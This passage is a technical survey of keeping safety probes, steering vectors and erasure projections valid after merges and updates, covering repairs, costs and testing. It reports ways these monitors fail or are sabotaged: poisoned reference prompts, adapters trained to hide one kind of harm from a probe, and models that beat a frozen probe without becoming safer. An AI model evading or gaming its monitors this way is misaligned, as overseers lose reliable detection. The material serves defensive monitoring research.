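Several methods use this idea. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the weight differences of a domain expert and an aligned model, and report safer experts that remain useful in their field. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which reduces the loss of safety without extra safety data. The operation is the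 same as Hu and colleagues' blend, but it has the opposite effect because the earlier model is the aligned one. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera et al. restore only the layers that have moved away from safe behavior, as measured by cosine similarity.

Ma and colleagues remove the unsafe part of a weight difference instead of adding a safe one. They subtract a public uncensored version of the chat model from the original and compute the main directions of the result in each layer. Before merging, they remove the components along those directions from the new model's weight difference. The method is closed-form and uses no harmful examples. The table shows compliance with harmful requests when the new model is uncensored and λ is 0.6.

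| Chat model | Before merging | Plain merge | Merge with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% |

Math scores stayed within two points of the plain merge. But the test was easy, because the models that supplied the directions had lost their refusals through the same procedure as the ones being merged. Ma and colleagues also tried a model that had lost its refusals through ordinary training. Only 0.1% of the energy in its weight difference was in the safety directions, about the same as for a harmless math model. The merge complied with 47% of requests without the projection and 45% with it. An operator therefore can't use a model's overlap with the safety directions to certify that it is safe to merge.

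Weight arithmetic can also carry safety training to a new base model. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal to take the difference between the old instruct model's weights and its base model's weights, then add it to a newer version of the base. This saves a round of training, but the resulting model still needs its own probes and thresholds because no one has fitted any to that combination of weights.

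### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of a frozen probe or steering vector on a merge of several models. The erasure studies discussed earlier cover fine-tuning and repeated edits, not merges.

*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) comes closest to testing safety tools on merged models. Sigrist and Waldis merged the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its math and code versions, then trained new linear probes on the last layer for more than 160 linguistic tasks. On word and sentence structure, the probes often did better on the merges than on either parent, even though the merges' scores on ordinary benchmarks were usually between the parents' or below both. This suggests that refitting a probe on a merge would work, but it is little evidence about whether a probe trained on a parent would work on the merge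 without refitting.

There is more reason to doubt frozen steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues moved them between instruct and math models from the same base and found almost no benefit. A vector might transfer better to a merge of the two models than from one to the other, because the merge contains part of the model the vector came from, but no one has measured this.

A useful experiment would start with a chat model and two of its fine-tunes, chosen so that a harmfulness probe from the chat model still works on only one fine-tune. The researcher would merge the fine-tunes at several values of λ, with simple averaging and with TIES, and apply three frozen tools from the chat model to every merge: the probe with its threshold, a refusal vector and a LEACE projection. For comparison, the researcher would also refit each tool on every merge. For both the frozen and refitted tools, the researcher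 would measure the probe's AUROC and false-positive rate, the refusals the vector produces at a matched false-refusal rate, and the AUROC of a new probe trained on the erased activations.

The researcher must also test the same frozen tools on both parents, because otherwise damage inherited from one parent would look like an effect of merging. The researcher should then compare each prompt's probe score on the merge with the weighted average of its scores on the parents. If the two agree closely across many pairs of models, operators could forecast a merge's scores from its parents' scores. If the tools do worse on some merges than on either parent, testing only the parents isn't enough.

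### Many candidates, each a new model

Developers can produce merges much faster than fine-tunes, because merging takes only arithmetic on stored weights and doesn't require a GPU. They often try many settings and keep the best. Sharma and colleagues tried more than 124 configurations to combine three fine-tunes. Refitting and checking the safety tools for 124 candidates would take more than five days at an hour per candidate, but only about two hours at a minute per candidate.

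It makes sense to run a check that takes little compute on every candidate, such as recomputing the safety direction and counting false alarms on stored benign prompts, and to save the compute-heavy tests for the finalists. Choosing the best performers first and checking the tools only on those would save an operator time, but the shortlist could easily include the Gemma blend that followed instructions well and did badly on ToxiGen.

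An operator may also be able to calculate some closed-form tools before building the merge. If activations blend linearly, the merged model's safety direction is the weighted average of its parents' directions. LEACE can't be calculated this way because it needs the covariance of the merged activations, which depends on how the parents' activations vary together. The parents' separate covariance matrices don't contain that information. Running the stored prompts through the finished merge provides what both tools need without assuming linearity.

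Developers may also repair a merge after building it, which creates another version to check. *Watch Where You Linearize* describes a correction that took about a minute for a merge of five small language models. The *DARTS* correction acts on the final layer, so it wouldn't affect a probe that reads the prompt at an earlier layer. If a probe uses the corrected final-layer activations, developers would need to recheck its threshold.

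## What recomputation costs, from resetting a threshold to retraining

An operator can repair a stale probe in ways that range from sorting a list of scores to training the language model itself. Duan puts such repairs in order, so that the operator tries the least demanding one first and moves to the next only if it fails. The table shows a longer version of that sequence. Every repair also requires running prompts through the updated model.

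| Repair | What changes | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reset | The threshold | Benign prompts | None beyond knowing that the prompts are benign |
| Restandardizing | The scaling of each coordinate | Prompts with the same harmful share as the training set | Enough to match that share |
| Realignment | A map from new activations to old ones | Any prompts, with both models' activations | None |
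| Refit by formula | The probe's weights | Harmful and benign prompts | One per prompt |
| Refit by logistic regression | The probe's weights | Harmful and benign prompts | One per prompt |
| Training through the model | An adapter, a trained steering vector or the model's own weights | Training examples | Usually one per example |

### Resetting the threshold

To restore a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model, sorts the probe's scores and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest. Shire and Kim tested this in the nine cells of their first phase. The false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh ones.

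When an update raises scores, resetting the threshold also loses the extra detections. After Mistral-7B's base-to-chat update, the frozen threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts but had a 15% false-positive rate. The reset threshold caught 35.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% before the update. In the other base models' cells, detection stayed near its old level or rose. The nine cells don't include the later Mistral chat update that halved detection, so we can't tell from them how well a reset repairs a threshold that has failed open.

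A reset is easy to sabotage by tampering with the reference prompts. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 reference prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. These had the ten highest scores in the set, so the new threshold was above the scores of every benign prompt and nearly every harmful one. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

An operator without stored benign prompts could instead use quantile transfer, which sets the new threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as the old one did. This works only if the share of harmful prompts stays constant. For example, a probe that flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones flags 1.74% of all prompts when 1% of traffic is harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% during the update, the harmful prompts flagged at the old threshold would alone exceed 1.74% of traffic, so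 the threshold has to rise until the probe catches only about 34% of them. In Shire and Kim's test of the same change, detection on their main dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

### Restandardizing the activations

Many probes rescale each coordinate of the activation before weighting it:

z = (x − m) / s

where m and s are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the training prompts. To restandardize, the operator recomputes m and s on the updated model and keeps the weights and the threshold. Because each coordinate gets its own correction, this can improve the probe's ranking as well as its alarm rate.

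The new prompts must contain the same proportion of harmful examples as the old training set. Suppose each activation is a single number that averages 0 on benign prompts and 3 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a balanced training set, m is 1.5 and s is 1.8, so a threshold of 2.33 becomes 0.46 after scaling. If the operator then recomputes m and s from benign prompts alone, they become 0 and 1. The threshold stays at 0.46, so the probe flags 32% of benign prompts instead of 1%, even though the model hasn't changed.

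Shire and Kim found the same failure in real models. Restandardizing with the balanced training prompts brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target. Restandardizing with traffic that was 1% harmful brought it to about five to ten times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. Using only benign prompts also overshot the target, and with either of these last two references the result was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cells. An operator who has only benign prompts should therefore reset the threshold and leave the scaling unchanged.

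### Realignment by ridge regression or rotation

To realign a probe, the operator needs activations from the old and new models on the same prompts, so they must have saved the old activations or still be able to run the old model.

Ridge regression chooses a matrix M and a constant vector c that minimize

Σ ‖M·x_new + c − x_old‖² + λ‖M‖²

where the last term penalizes large entries in M. After subtracting each model's average activation, let C be the sum of x_old·x_newᵀ over the prompts and let D be the sum of x_new·x_newᵀ. The solution is

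M = C(D + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Procrustes alignment allows M only to rotate or reflect. A singular value decomposition factors C into USVᵀ, and the best rotation is M = UVᵀ.

The prompts don't supply enough data to fully determine the ridge map. With activations of 4,096 numbers, M has 16.8 million entries, but 1,000 prompts supply only 4.1 million target values. The ridge penalty shrinks whatever the prompts don't determine. A rotation can't shrink anything, but it also can't undo stretching, and Dingeto found that rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift in small models.

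Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update. The frozen probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment fixed the other 111.

| Probe | Needed repair | Fixed by realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 of 54 | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 of 54 | 27 |
| High-stakes | 24 of 54 | 24 |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 of 54 | 9 |

The repair brought the privacy probes' AUROC, which had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models' activations.

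### Why realignment succeeds in one study and fails in another

Shire and Kim also tried realignment, on 27 updates and fine-tunes, and it often missed the target false-positive rate.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probes before repair | 111 of 216 had lost too much AUROC | None had |
| Criterion for success | Recovers half of the lost AUROC, or raises AUROC above 0.70 | False-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of the target |
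| Ridge realignment | 111 of 111 succeeded (type of map not specified) | 0 of 27 succeeded |
| Procrustes realignment | – | 14 of 27 succeeded |
| Threshold reset | Can't succeed, because it doesn't change AUROC | Succeeded in all nine cells tested |

A realigned probe can pass the AUROC criterion but fail the other criterion. Suppose a ridge map restores the ranking perfectly but shrinks every score by 11%. The AUROC is the same as on the old model, but with the threshold still at 2.33, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.46% and detection falls from 75% to 65%. Lowering the threshold to 2.08 restores both rates. Such shrinkage may explain some of the ridge map's failures, but Shire and Kim don't report how much each map shrank the scores.

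If a probe still ranks inputs as it did before the model changed, resetting the threshold is enough. If it has lost that ranking, the operator has to realign or refit the probe and then reset the threshold, because either repair changes the scores.

Duan reports that no probe needed score calibration, a step between realignment and refitting, but this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Calibration ordinarily rescales scores without reordering them, so it can't raise AUROC and couldn't have passed Duan's test. A concurrent study described by Shire and Kim also reports less favorable results for realignment. On OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes, but in some cases the realigned probe did worse than the refit probe or even the frozen one.

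### Refitting by formula or by logistic regression

To refit a probe, the operator runs labeled prompts through the updated model and computes new weights. The simplest formula is the difference between the group averages,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Least squares instead finds the weights whose scores come closest to 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones. Without a penalty, its weights point along

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

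where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. LEACE, the erasure method, also depends on an inverse covariance and belongs at this level of the ladder.

The inverse matters when coordinates share noise. Suppose the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both coordinates have variance 1 within each group, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (2, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight and achieves an AUROC of 0.921. Least squares gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate does not indicate harm by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels noise in the first and raises the AUROC to 0.991.

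Logistic regression pursues a similar goal by iteration. Shire and Kim minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σ loss

where the loss is the cross-entropy on each prompt and C sets how much the data count against the penalty. The function is convex and the penalty gives it a single minimum, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer once the algorithm has converged.

Refitting solves the same problem as realignment, and it isn't clear that the operator should try realignment first. Duan's refit probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, as realignment did. Duan places retraining at the top of the ladder because it needs labels, but the operator usually had labels when fitting the original probe, and a harmful prompt is still harmful after an update. If the operator kept those prompts, refitting needs no new labels and no old activations. Realignment is the better choice for someone who has lost the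 labeled data or never had it, such as a company that bought a finished probe.

For updates like Shire and Kim's, refitting a probe adds little beyond resetting its threshold. They refitted probes at every layer tested in 16 comparisons, and the median gain in AUROC was 0.002.

### Training through the model

Training some tools requires gradients that pass through the language model, so every training step runs the model forward and backward. These tools include steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning, like those Sinii and colleagues moved between models, and LoRA adapters that change what a model does.

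*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the probe itself needed repeated refitting during such training. The researchers started with two chat models that complied with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed and Mistral 7B. They trained a LoRA adapter for 50 steps to move each model's activations to the harmless side of a probe, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. They compared three ways of handling the probe:

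- A frozen probe never changed.
- A continuously updated probe started from its previous weights after each model step and trained for another 2,000 steps.
- A retrained probe started from scratch after each model step and trained for 5,000 steps.

With frozen probes, the models learned to reduce the training loss to zero without changing their behavior. Their answers were still harmful, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful request. Both kinds of refitting made the answers much less harmful and worked about equally well, so carrying over the old weights saved steps.

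The frozen probe failed mainly because harmful and harmless activations moved together across its boundary, although the refit probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees. The activations remained separable, and new linear probes fitted after training reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 under all three regimes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. An operator who used the frozen probe only as a monitor might therefore have fixed it by resetting its threshold. It would still have been useless as a training target, because the model could move its activations past the new threshold too.

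The experiment is a harsher test than most probes will face, because an ordinary update doesn't push against the probe in this way. The safer models also had serious faults. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled.

Each refit used the same 1,500 labeled completions. If the completions average 100 tokens and the researchers ran all of them through the model after every step, 50 refits would require forward passes on 7.5 million tokens, while the model generated at most about 205,000 tokens for its own training. Refitting after a monthly release takes almost no compute, but refitting at every training step can take more compute than any other part of the process.

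### A compute example for an 8-billion-parameter model

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many as the forward pass. LoRA takes about four, since it skips the gradients for the frozen weights.

Suppose the operator has 2,000 labeled prompts of 100 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens. One forward pass takes

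2 × 8 billion × 200,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

and fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is 150 times as many. A factor of 50 comes from the number of tokens and a factor of 3 from the backward pass. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the forward pass takes eight seconds and the fine-tuning 20 minutes.

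The next table shows what each repair adds once the activations are available, for one layer with 4,096 numbers. The figures are rough.

| Step | Operations | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over 200,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 100% |
| Difference of means | 8 × 10⁶ | Under 0.000001% |
| Least squares | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.003% |
| Logistic regression, 2,000 iterations | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.002% |
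| Ridge realignment | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.01% |
| Procrustes realignment | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.04% |
| LoRA on 10 million tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000% |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 15,000% |

Logistic regression takes about as much computation as least squares, even though it is iterative and least squares has a closed-form solution. Tuning it adds little. Shire and Kim tried eight values of C, and for Mistral they did so at 17 layers with five splits of the data, which makes 680 fits. At the size of this example, all 680 would take about 1.4% as much computation as the forward pass. So a closed-form method doesn't necessarily take much less computation than an optimization-based one. The large jump in the table comes when the optimization has to run through the language model.

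That boundary doesn't depend on whether the tool changes the model's weights. *GROM* (2026) describes a way to make a model forget selected material by solving one equation per edited layer, with no backward pass. It reports that this takes seconds, compared with minutes for other methods. Training a steering vector with reinforcement learning doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs a backward pass at every step.

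Training through the model once takes twenty minutes of GPU time, which costs about a dollar at $3 an hour, so it becomes expensive only when the operator has to repeat it many times. For 124 candidate merges, the forward passes would take 17 minutes and the fine-tuning 41 hours. Fine-tuning also requires more memory. Training all the weights with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes to run the model at 16-bit precision. LoRA avoids most of that increase.

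A new adapter also updates the model. Fine-tuning to repair one safeguard may make the probes, projections and thresholds stale, so the operator has to check them all. Resetting a threshold or refitting a probe that only reads activations does not have this effect.

### Telling drift from noise

If a recomputed tool differs from the old one, the model may have changed or the method may give a slightly different answer each time. Closed-form and convex methods remove one source of variation, the random seed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained hundreds of probes on stored activations with the same seeds and got the same results. Any differences it measured came from the numerical precision and batch size used to extract the activations. Some of those probes were small neural networks, for which a different seed could have changed the outcome, but the paper didn't test that.

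The choice of training prompts affects a direction found by a logistic probe more than one found by a difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two methods on 25 tasks. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. Their median cosine similarity was 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though any two training sets shared three-quarters of their questions. The corresponding figure for the difference of means was 0.99 in both models.

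This can make an unchanged model seem to have changed. A cosine of 0.83 is an angle of 34 degrees, about as large as the rotations that Tsatsos measured after distillation. Someone who fitted a logistic probe before and after an update, on somewhat different prompts, could see such an angle even if the update had done nothing. With the difference of means, the angle from noise would be about 8 degrees. When two estimates of one direction have a cosine of r on average, and the true directions before and after an update have a cosine of c, the operator can expect to observe roughly

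observed cosine = c × r

A true rotation of 35 degrees would look like 36 degrees with the difference of means and 47 degrees with the probe weights. Using the same prompts on both models reduces this overestimate, because the two estimates then share much of their sampling error.

The instability probably has little to do with iteration. Logistic regression and least squares both give weight to coordinates that only cancel noise, and those weights depend on correlations that are hard to estimate. In the two-number example, the weight of −0.8 comes entirely from the correlation. A least-squares probe should therefore be about as unstable as a logistic one, even though a formula gives its weights without iteration. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix removes the noise correction and gives a vector that the chain-of-thought paper calls the pattern. The pattern was as stable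 as the difference of means and almost identical to it, so an operator can detect harm with logistic regression and measure drift by comparing patterns.

The penalty needs to stay fixed as well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that changing it altered which features a logistic truth probe relied on, while training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

Differences of means can be unreliable too. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides the topics in half and computes a direction from each half. For English text in one small model, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.858 using differences of means and 0.516 using probe weights. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method found a stable direction that an operator could track across updates. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification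 and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of split to set a ceiling on expected similarity, and judges other comparisons against it instead of against 1.

Methods that train through the model give results that vary with the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two methods, RepNoise and BECON, that train an open-weight model to resist later harmful fine-tuning. The researchers ran each method with three seeds and attacked the resulting models for 20 epochs. Lower scores mean less harmful output.

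| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 1.7 |

An operator who trained RepNoise once before an update and once after it could see a change of almost 29 points that was unrelated to the update. To detect a real change of 10 points with 80% power, they would need about 35 runs on each version of the model. At 20 minutes per run, that is 23 hours of GPU time, whereas a closed-form tool needs only one run on each version. Some trained tools are much easier to track than others, and BECON would need only a run or two. These run counts are rough, because three seeds give only a crude estimate of the spread.

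This noise is easy to overlook because published error bars often reflect only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats LoRA training, changing only the seed, and finds about twice as much variation between runs as the usual error bar suggests. The seed used to train the update under study also affects the results. When Duan trained the same safety adapter with three seeds, the median change in a probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.024, nearly half of the 0.05 that counts as a big drop.

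To check a retrained tool against the old one, the operator has to compare what they do on the same prompts, because comparing their weights doesn't help. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), LoRA adapters trained with different seeds had nearly perpendicular weights, but the changes they made to the final features had a similarity of 0.86. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) describes training several steering vectors in sequence, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and finds that later vectors still improve the model, though usually less. A retrained vector that points in a new direction may therefore be another solution to the same problem.

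### When labels cost more than computing

A probe for a new kind of harm needs new labels, and these can cost far more than the computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many. They trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and one million labels, and defined the error E as 1 minus the AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error approaches a floor that depends on the model's size:

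E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For probes that judge whether statements are true, on the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B is 3,400. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is guessing. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks to zero. The next table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, at an assumed price of 50 cents per label and $3 per GPU-hour, with prompts of 100 tokens.

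| Labels | Predicted AUROC | Cost of labels | Cost of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.684 | $500 | Under 1 cent |
| 10,000 | 0.862 | $5,000 | 3 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.900 | $50,000 | 33 cents |

Even at a tenth of a cent each, labels would cost hundreds of times as much as the forward pass. The last 90,000 labels add less than 0.04 to the AUROC, so most operators would stop labeling much earlier. The formula is approximate and differs from the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst.

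These tasks are also deliberately hard. Wu and Wei built their data from pairs of examples that share every word except the ones that decide the label. On some public safety datasets, by contrast, a probe comes close to its best AUROC with 32 labels. The number of labels needed also varies between model families, with B ranging from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5. It varies between probes too. A probe that reads only the last token approaches its floor with fewer labels, but one that reads every layer and token does better when labels are plentiful.

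After many model updates, the operator can retrain a probe without new labels, although Wu and Wei write that each new model needs a new probe and that retraining it requires new labels. If the label describes a fixed text, such as a request for help with a weapon, it stays valid for every later model, and the training experiment with 50 refits used one set of labels throughout. The operator needs new labels when the rules change, when attackers find a new technique, or when the label depends on what the model does. A probe for lying, for instance, may need examples in which the updated model contradicts its own beliefs, and someone has to collect and judge those again.

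A larger successor may need fewer labels than the model it replaces. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, while the largest (72 billion) needed 240.

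## What has to be verified again after each update

Refitting a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model takes seconds of computing. Showing that the refitted probe works can take thousands of times as much, because it requires enough labeled prompts and judged answers to tell a real change from chance.

### What each tool has to show

A probe or filter has to catch enough of each kind of harm while raising few false alarms, and a probe should still beat a classifier that uses only the text. A steering vector has to change the behavior it targets without making the model refuse benign requests or become less capable. An erasure projection has to remove the concept well enough that a new probe can't detect it in the activations.

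| Tool | What to show | Example of a standard | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or filter | False-positive rate | Estimate a 1% rate to within a fifth of its value | 9,500 benign |
| Probe or filter | Detection of each kind of harm | Notice a fall from 75% to 65% | 124 per kind |
| Steering vector | Intended effect | Notice a 20-point rise in refusals | 47 harmful |
| Steering vector | False refusals | Rule out a 2-point rise | 620 benign |
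| Steering vector | Ordinary ability | Rule out a 2-point loss | 1,550 questions |
| Erasure projection | Residual readability | Show that a new probe's AUROC is below 0.55 | 410 per group |

The four middle rows compare two versions on the same prompts, such as a probe before and after an update. The number of prompts depends on the share f whose result changes and on the net change d:

n = 6.2 × f / d²

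The factor 6.2 is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% false alarm rate. If the updated probe newly misses 15% of the prompts and newly catches 5%, f is 0.20, d is 0.10 and n is 124. The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to rule out a change of size d when there is none.

Side effects take more testing than the intended effect because even small side effects matter. If steering changes 30% of the results on harmful requests, 47 prompts are enough to detect a 20-point gain. Ruling out a 2-point rise in false refusals takes 620 prompts, even if only 4% of the results change. For ordinary ability, the table assumes that 10% of the results change. The model must answer each prompt twice, with and without the steering vector, and a person or another model must judge the answers.

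The 410 prompts per group for an erasure projection cover only scoring the new probe, and training it takes additional labeled prompts. A probe trained on too few labels will fail to detect a concept even where it is easy to read. The probe's failure to read an erased concept is therefore good evidence that the erasure worked only if the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of labels, succeeds on the unerased activations.

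### Detection for each kind of harm

A probe's average detection rate over all harmful prompts can hide a serious gap. If a probe detects 75% of prompts in each of ten equally common kinds of harm, and its detection of one kind drops to 25%, the average only drops to 70%.

Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls the update can create such a gap on purpose. They trained small adapters to lower a probe's scores on one kind of harm while keeping the model's other behavior close to that of a clean update. They made 30 attacked models, one for each combination of three kinds of harm, two attack strengths and five random seeds. At the higher strength, the attack succeeded on one of the three kinds of harm in three of five seeds. Detection of that harm fell by at least 10 points even after a threshold reset, and neither the AUROC criteria nor the estimated-rate check flagged the drop.

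A set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per kind, which the attacker hadn't used, exposed all successful attacks. Shire and Kim designed this check after scoring the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it, so it may do worse against someone who expects it. Under the assumptions behind the 124 prompts in the table, sets of this size can reliably reveal drops of 11 to 16 points. They are most useful to operators who download fine-tuned models from people they don't know.

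### Counting false alarms

If a probe's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n independent benign prompts trigger no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% rate, this chance drops below 5% at 299 prompts, so an operator who sees no false alarms in 299 prompts can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 prompts without a false alarm.

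This test rejects many good probes. A probe with a true alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 prompts without an alarm only 22% of the time. Allowing up to ten alarms in about 1,700 prompts gives the same confidence and passes that probe about three times in four. A probe with a rate of exactly 1% nearly always fails either version, because both are meant to prove that the rate is below 1%. An operator who has to prove this should therefore aim for a lower rate when choosing a threshold.

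Estimating the false-alarm rate takes much more data than ruling out a high one. For a rate of 1% and a margin of a fifth of that rate, the formula from the discussion of filter thresholds gives 10,000 prompts, or about 9,500 without its rounding. In 9,500 prompts, the operator would expect about 95 false alarms, give or take 19.

These formulas assume independent prompts, but an agent's steps aren't independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the operator's burden depends on how many tasks raise a false alarm, not how many probe readings do. If the probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps, about 40% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm if the steps were independent. When the steps are dependent, the share can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator who monitors agents should count whole tasks, so a thousand steps from 50 tasks provide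 only 50 independent tests.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator can use the same benign examples to choose a threshold and to prove a guarantee about its false-positive rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two such guarantees. The monitors in the paper score an answer as the model writes it and raise an alarm the first time the safety score falls below the threshold. Any alarm during a safe answer counts as a false positive.

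The weaker guarantee keeps the false-positive rate below the target on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. It requires

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

on n safe examples. The stronger guarantee keeps the rate below the target for at least 95% of those calibration sets. Gao computes it by sorting the benign scores and placing the threshold at the r-th highest. The method chooses the largest r for which the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is still within the target. A new input raises an alarm only if its score is above that threshold.

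The next table shows both guarantees for a target of 1%, using the earlier example in which benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Guarantee | Benign prompts | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% | 74% |
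| 95% confidence | 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 3% | 65% |
| 95% confidence | 5,000 | 39th-highest score | 0.8% | Under 5% | 72% |

With 1,000 benign prompts, the stronger guarantee lowers detection by nine points, and with 5,000 it lowers detection by two. Collecting more benign prompts therefore improves detection without any change to the probe.

No alarm threshold qualifies when there are too few benign examples. At 95% confidence, a 5% false-alarm target needs at least 59 independent benign examples, and a 10% target needs at least 29. Gao had only 23 in a test of agents that use business software through a browser, so the method left the alarm off. Gao doesn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

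Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as real traffic. The stronger one, as Gao computes it, also needs the examples to be independent. An update breaks the first assumption for scores from the old model, so the operator has to compute new scores. Shire and Kim note that their threshold reset has no such guarantee, but that a reset could have one if the benign prompts came from the deployment's own traffic and the scores from the updated model. For a monitor that reads answers, as Schirmer and colleagues' does, the updated model also has to write new answers, and someone has to label them.

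The same-distribution assumption can fail even when the model stays fixed. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. With 100 calibration cases, one threshold had a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms in 18.7% of the test cases. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a result at least that bad would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in a way that affected the probe.

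A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure useful detection either. Another AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, all the monitors controlled false alarms on two sets of harmful conversations. Detection was close to 100% on one set with a classifier trained on similar data, but below 80% on the other with a general-purpose classifier. Setting the threshold to limit missed detections instead requires labeled unsafe examples and puts no limit on false alarms, so it works well only if the underlying score separates safe from unsafe examples.

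Some monitors avoid recalibration by continuously adjusting their own thresholds to keep the alarm rate on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor also adapts to slow faults. If a series of small updates pushes harmful prompts toward the benign side, the alarm rate can stay on target while the monitor catches fewer and fewer of them.

### Many tools, many updates

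Suppose an operator has six probes, each meant to catch ten kinds of harm, and updates the model every 25 days. Each update requires 60 detection tests and six false-alarm tests, or about 990 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a problem, a harmless update produces 3.3 wrong flags on average. If the tests are independent, 97% of harmless updates would produce at least one.

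The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag at 5%, each of the 66 tests must use a significance level of 0.05 / 66, or 0.076%. The factor in the sample-size formula rises from 6.2 to 16.1, so each detection test needs about 320 prompts instead of 124. Holm's method can detect slightly more with the same data. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 66, the next with 0.05 / 65, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

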